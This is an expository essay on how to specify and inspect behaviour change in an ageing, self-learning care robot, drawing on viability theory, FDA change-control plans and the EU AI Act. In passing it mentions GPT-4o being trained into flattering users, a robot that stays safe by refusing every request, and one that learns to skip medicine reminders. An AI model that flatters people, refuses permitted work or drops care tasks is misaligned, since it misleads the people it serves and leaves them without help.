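Suppose an inspector tests the robot every three months and allows a fall of up to two percentage points since the previous test. The acceptance rate falls by 1.5 points between tests. Even with perfect measurements, the robot passes every test, and after six tests its rate has fallen from 95 to 86 per cent. If the inspector had compared each result with the launch rate instead, the robot would have failed the second test, when the total fall reached three points.

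The manufacturer knows the design best, but it might save money by treating the behaviour of its ageing robots as the new normal. The man knows what help he wants, but he may adapt too. If he stops asking for the laundry after several refusals, the robot's record will show fewer refusals even though he gets no more help. An independent service could keep the launch answers and the meters, and record each change the man asks for with its date and reason. It would then compare the robot with both the original and amended answers. A person would still have to judge which of the man's wishes should override the original instructions.

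### Essential variables within limits

A third approach lets the robot change as long as a few important quantities stay within limits. Suppose the only such quantity is battery charge, which must never fall below 100 watt-hours, the amount the robot needs to reach the man anywhere in the house and call for help.

If the robot is in the garden with 120 watt-hours and needs 30 to reach its charger, it has not yet broken the limit but can no longer avoid doing so, so checking the present charge is not enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives this as the reason a controller cannot just avoid forbidden states one step at a time. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the problem with a toy spaceship. In states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay safe forever, while in state 4 it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. State 3 is safe even though the ship can never get back to state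 1 or 2, so safety does not require being able to return to the original condition.

Viability theory, the mathematics of staying within limits, calls the safe starting points the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines it as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure at all times with probability one. Since no ageing robot can stay safe for ever, a more practical definition adds a time horizon T and a small permitted risk ρ:

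V(T) = all states from which some way of acting keeps every essential variable within its limits for time T, with probability at least 1 − ρ

The specification then requires the robot to stay within V(T). *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar kernel with a finite horizon to reduce failures while a system is learning. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the kernel one step at a time, and the set of safe states stays the same or shrinks as the horizon grows. Because the safe set can depend on the horizon, a specification that omits the horizon is incomplete.

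For the care robot, suppose that a power cut disables the charger and the robot uses 20 watt-hours an hour while waiting. It must begin the power cut with at least 100 + 20T watt-hours:

| Length of power cut | Charge needed at the start (watt-hours) | New battery | Aged battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 120 | Possible | Possible |
| 8 hours | 260 | Possible | Possible |
| 24 hours | 580 | Possible | Impossible |

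The requirement to survive a day without external power was realistic at launch, but the aged robot can't meet it even when fully charged. Its learned behaviour may not have changed. The designers would have to replace the battery, reduce the robot's power consumption or shorten the required survival time, and only the last of these changes the specification.

With an eight-hour horizon, the aged robot can do the laundry from a full charge, because it would have 430 watt-hours left. A safety filter could apply this test instead of the 10 per cent limit. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, such a filter restricts the system to policies that keep it viable, but designers have to set up the learning problem carefully to get a valid filter. If the robot learned its filter on the same ageing chip as its other skills, the filter could drift with them.

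*A Learnable Safety Measure* also suggests a useful quantity to monitor in service: how many of the actions available in each state would keep the system viable. Starting from a full charge and keeping the eight-hour reserve, the new robot can use up to 740 watt-hours on errands, and the aged robot up to 240. A 50 per cent loss of battery capacity has therefore reduced the energy available for errands by 68 per cent. Monitoring this figure would warn an operator long before the robot broke a limit.

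The specification leaves out the robot's purpose, because a care robot could keep its charge within limits by staying on its charger and refusing every request. Barrett raises a similar objection to enactive theory, which derives values from what keeps an organism going. He calls its norms "purely proscriptive", meaning they rule out some conditions but do not specify what is worth doing among the rest.

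A norm can also specify which way a system should change. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran describes a model of a simple metabolism with a viable region and a precarious one, where the system tends to die unless its surroundings change. An action follows the norm if it helps bring about the change that would return the system to the viable region. In a related account, Barandiaran distinguishes parts that help too slowly from those that push the wrong way or have no effect. By this norm, a robot with a low charge should look for a socket, but a robot with plenty of charge would still have no reason to fetch the laundry.

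The same specification forbids some actions the robot ought to take. Suppose the man falls in the garden while the robot has 110 watt-hours of charge, and reaching him takes 30. Going to him would bring the charge below the limit, which the designers set so that the robot could reach him in an emergency. They could add the time he spends waiting for help as another essential variable and give it priority over charge. They would then have to list every such outcome that matters and decide which limits take priority when they conflict.

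The operator has to measure the battery's charge and capacity, and the energy the robot uses on each errand and at rest, with instruments that the robot's learning cannot affect. An error in any of these measurements can move the boundary of the viable region without any sign in the robot's behaviour.

### Change only through approved causes

The last specification allows behaviour to change, but only for reasons that someone has approved. To state it precisely, divide the change in the robot's acceptance rate, Δp, among its causes:

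Δp = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ + u

Each Δ is the effect of one approved cause and must stay within a limit set for that cause. The remainder u is the unexplained change, which must also stay small. Without a limit, approving "battery ageing" as a cause would allow the robot to refuse more and more until it did nothing.

Suppose the acceptance rate on a set of errands has fallen by 25 percentage points. The operator fits a new battery for a day and repeats the test, and the rate rises by 20 points. The man's recorded instructions account for another three points of the fall, leaving two unexplained. If the designers allowed up to ten points for battery ageing and three for unexplained change, the robot fails because of its battery. The remedy is a new battery, and it would be a mistake to retrain the robot to ignore the battery's state.

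A battery is easy to test because a technician can swap it without disturbing what the robot has learned. Drift in a phase-change cell is harder to isolate because the same cell also holds some of the learning. The separate effects of drift and learning may also not sum to the total change. If the robot has learned to compensate for a weak motor, the size of each effect will depend on which one the engineer removes first. The specification would then need a rule for dividing the shared part between them.

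Approved causes can also have bad effects. OpenAI chose the training that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The care robot might learn from the man's feedback, an approved source, to stop reminding him about medicine he dislikes. Preferences the robot learns from its own experience raise a further difficulty, because a worn part may have affected that experience.

The specification can also forbid harmless or helpful changes. A larger replacement battery would let the robot accept more errands, but this change would count as a violation if nobody had listed a larger battery as an approved cause. The designers can prevent some of these cases by approving ranges of change, but they cannot foresee all of them.

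### Planned changes under US rules

Regulators already use a version of this approach for software that learns. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and can then make them without a new marketing submission for each. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that the law covers all types of medical device and that the plans are optional.

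FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is dated August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance sets out when a modification still requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding.

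In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". It can also include changes that differ between devices, if the manufacturer explains what local conditions would justify them. The agency suggests limiting the range of automatic updates.

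Several of its recommendations apply to a moving reference. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which would catch the slow decline that the care robot's inspector missed. In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of a patient monitor wants fewer false alarms, but the monitor's ability to detect real instability must stay within a set margin of the original device's. In another, the maker of ventilator software retrains it as planned but has to judge the result by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the maker needs a new submission.

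The legal baseline for a device can change, but only after a review by someone outside the company. Under 510(k), one of the routes to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The comparison must use the earlier device as it was before any changes under its plan. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission, the manufacturer can use that version for the comparison.

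Under the guidance, a manufacturer should also explain how it will keep test data separate from training data, and how it will prevent its developers from learning too much about test data they use repeatedly. A robot that learns in place adds another possible leak, because it may learn from the test while being tested.

Two of the safeguards depend on the manufacturer being able to withhold or reverse a change. If a modification fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the modification. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also say whether it has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. When a machine learns in place, the change has already happened by the time anyone can test it, and there may be no earlier version to return to. The manufacturer could limit the damage by switching learning off or restricting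 what the robot may do until it passes the tests, but neither would undo the change.

These plans cover modifications that a manufacturer intends to make, so they do not cover physical ageing itself, such as a battery losing half its capacity. A plan could include retraining to compensate for wear, since the guidance gives drift in the data as one possible trigger for retraining. The guidance also recommends testing how software changes affect the hardware, and calls for manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release. That monitoring might detect the effects of an ageing battery, but it would not authorise them in advance.

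The care robot might not come under these rules. The FDA regulates only some AI applications in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A robot that adjusts a patient's treatment would be much more likely to qualify than one that carries laundry.

### Planned changes under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), which appears in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider settled them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

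These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A care robot would more likely belong to the second group. How the rules apply to it may depend on whether the law treats it as a medical device or as machinery, because AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional agreement in May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from having to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

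The rule for learning systems does not mention physical ageing. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, is broader here and calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs which may affect the compliance" of a high-risk system. Read literally, this could include a worn battery or a drifting chip, but the recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Its exception covers only systems that adapt how they carry out their functions, so a provider could not easily use it to excuse wear.

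Hardware that learns in place would make the exception hard to apply. Suppose the provider had documented that the robot's limit might move between 8 and 12 per cent as it learned the man's needs, and an inspector later found it at 9. The exception covers changes from learning, but the limit might have moved through drift. An inspector who checked only the range would accept the change in either case, so applying the exception as written would require knowing the cause. A range check would also miss the problem with the aged battery, because the limit is still exactly 10 per cent even though the man has to carry his own laundry.
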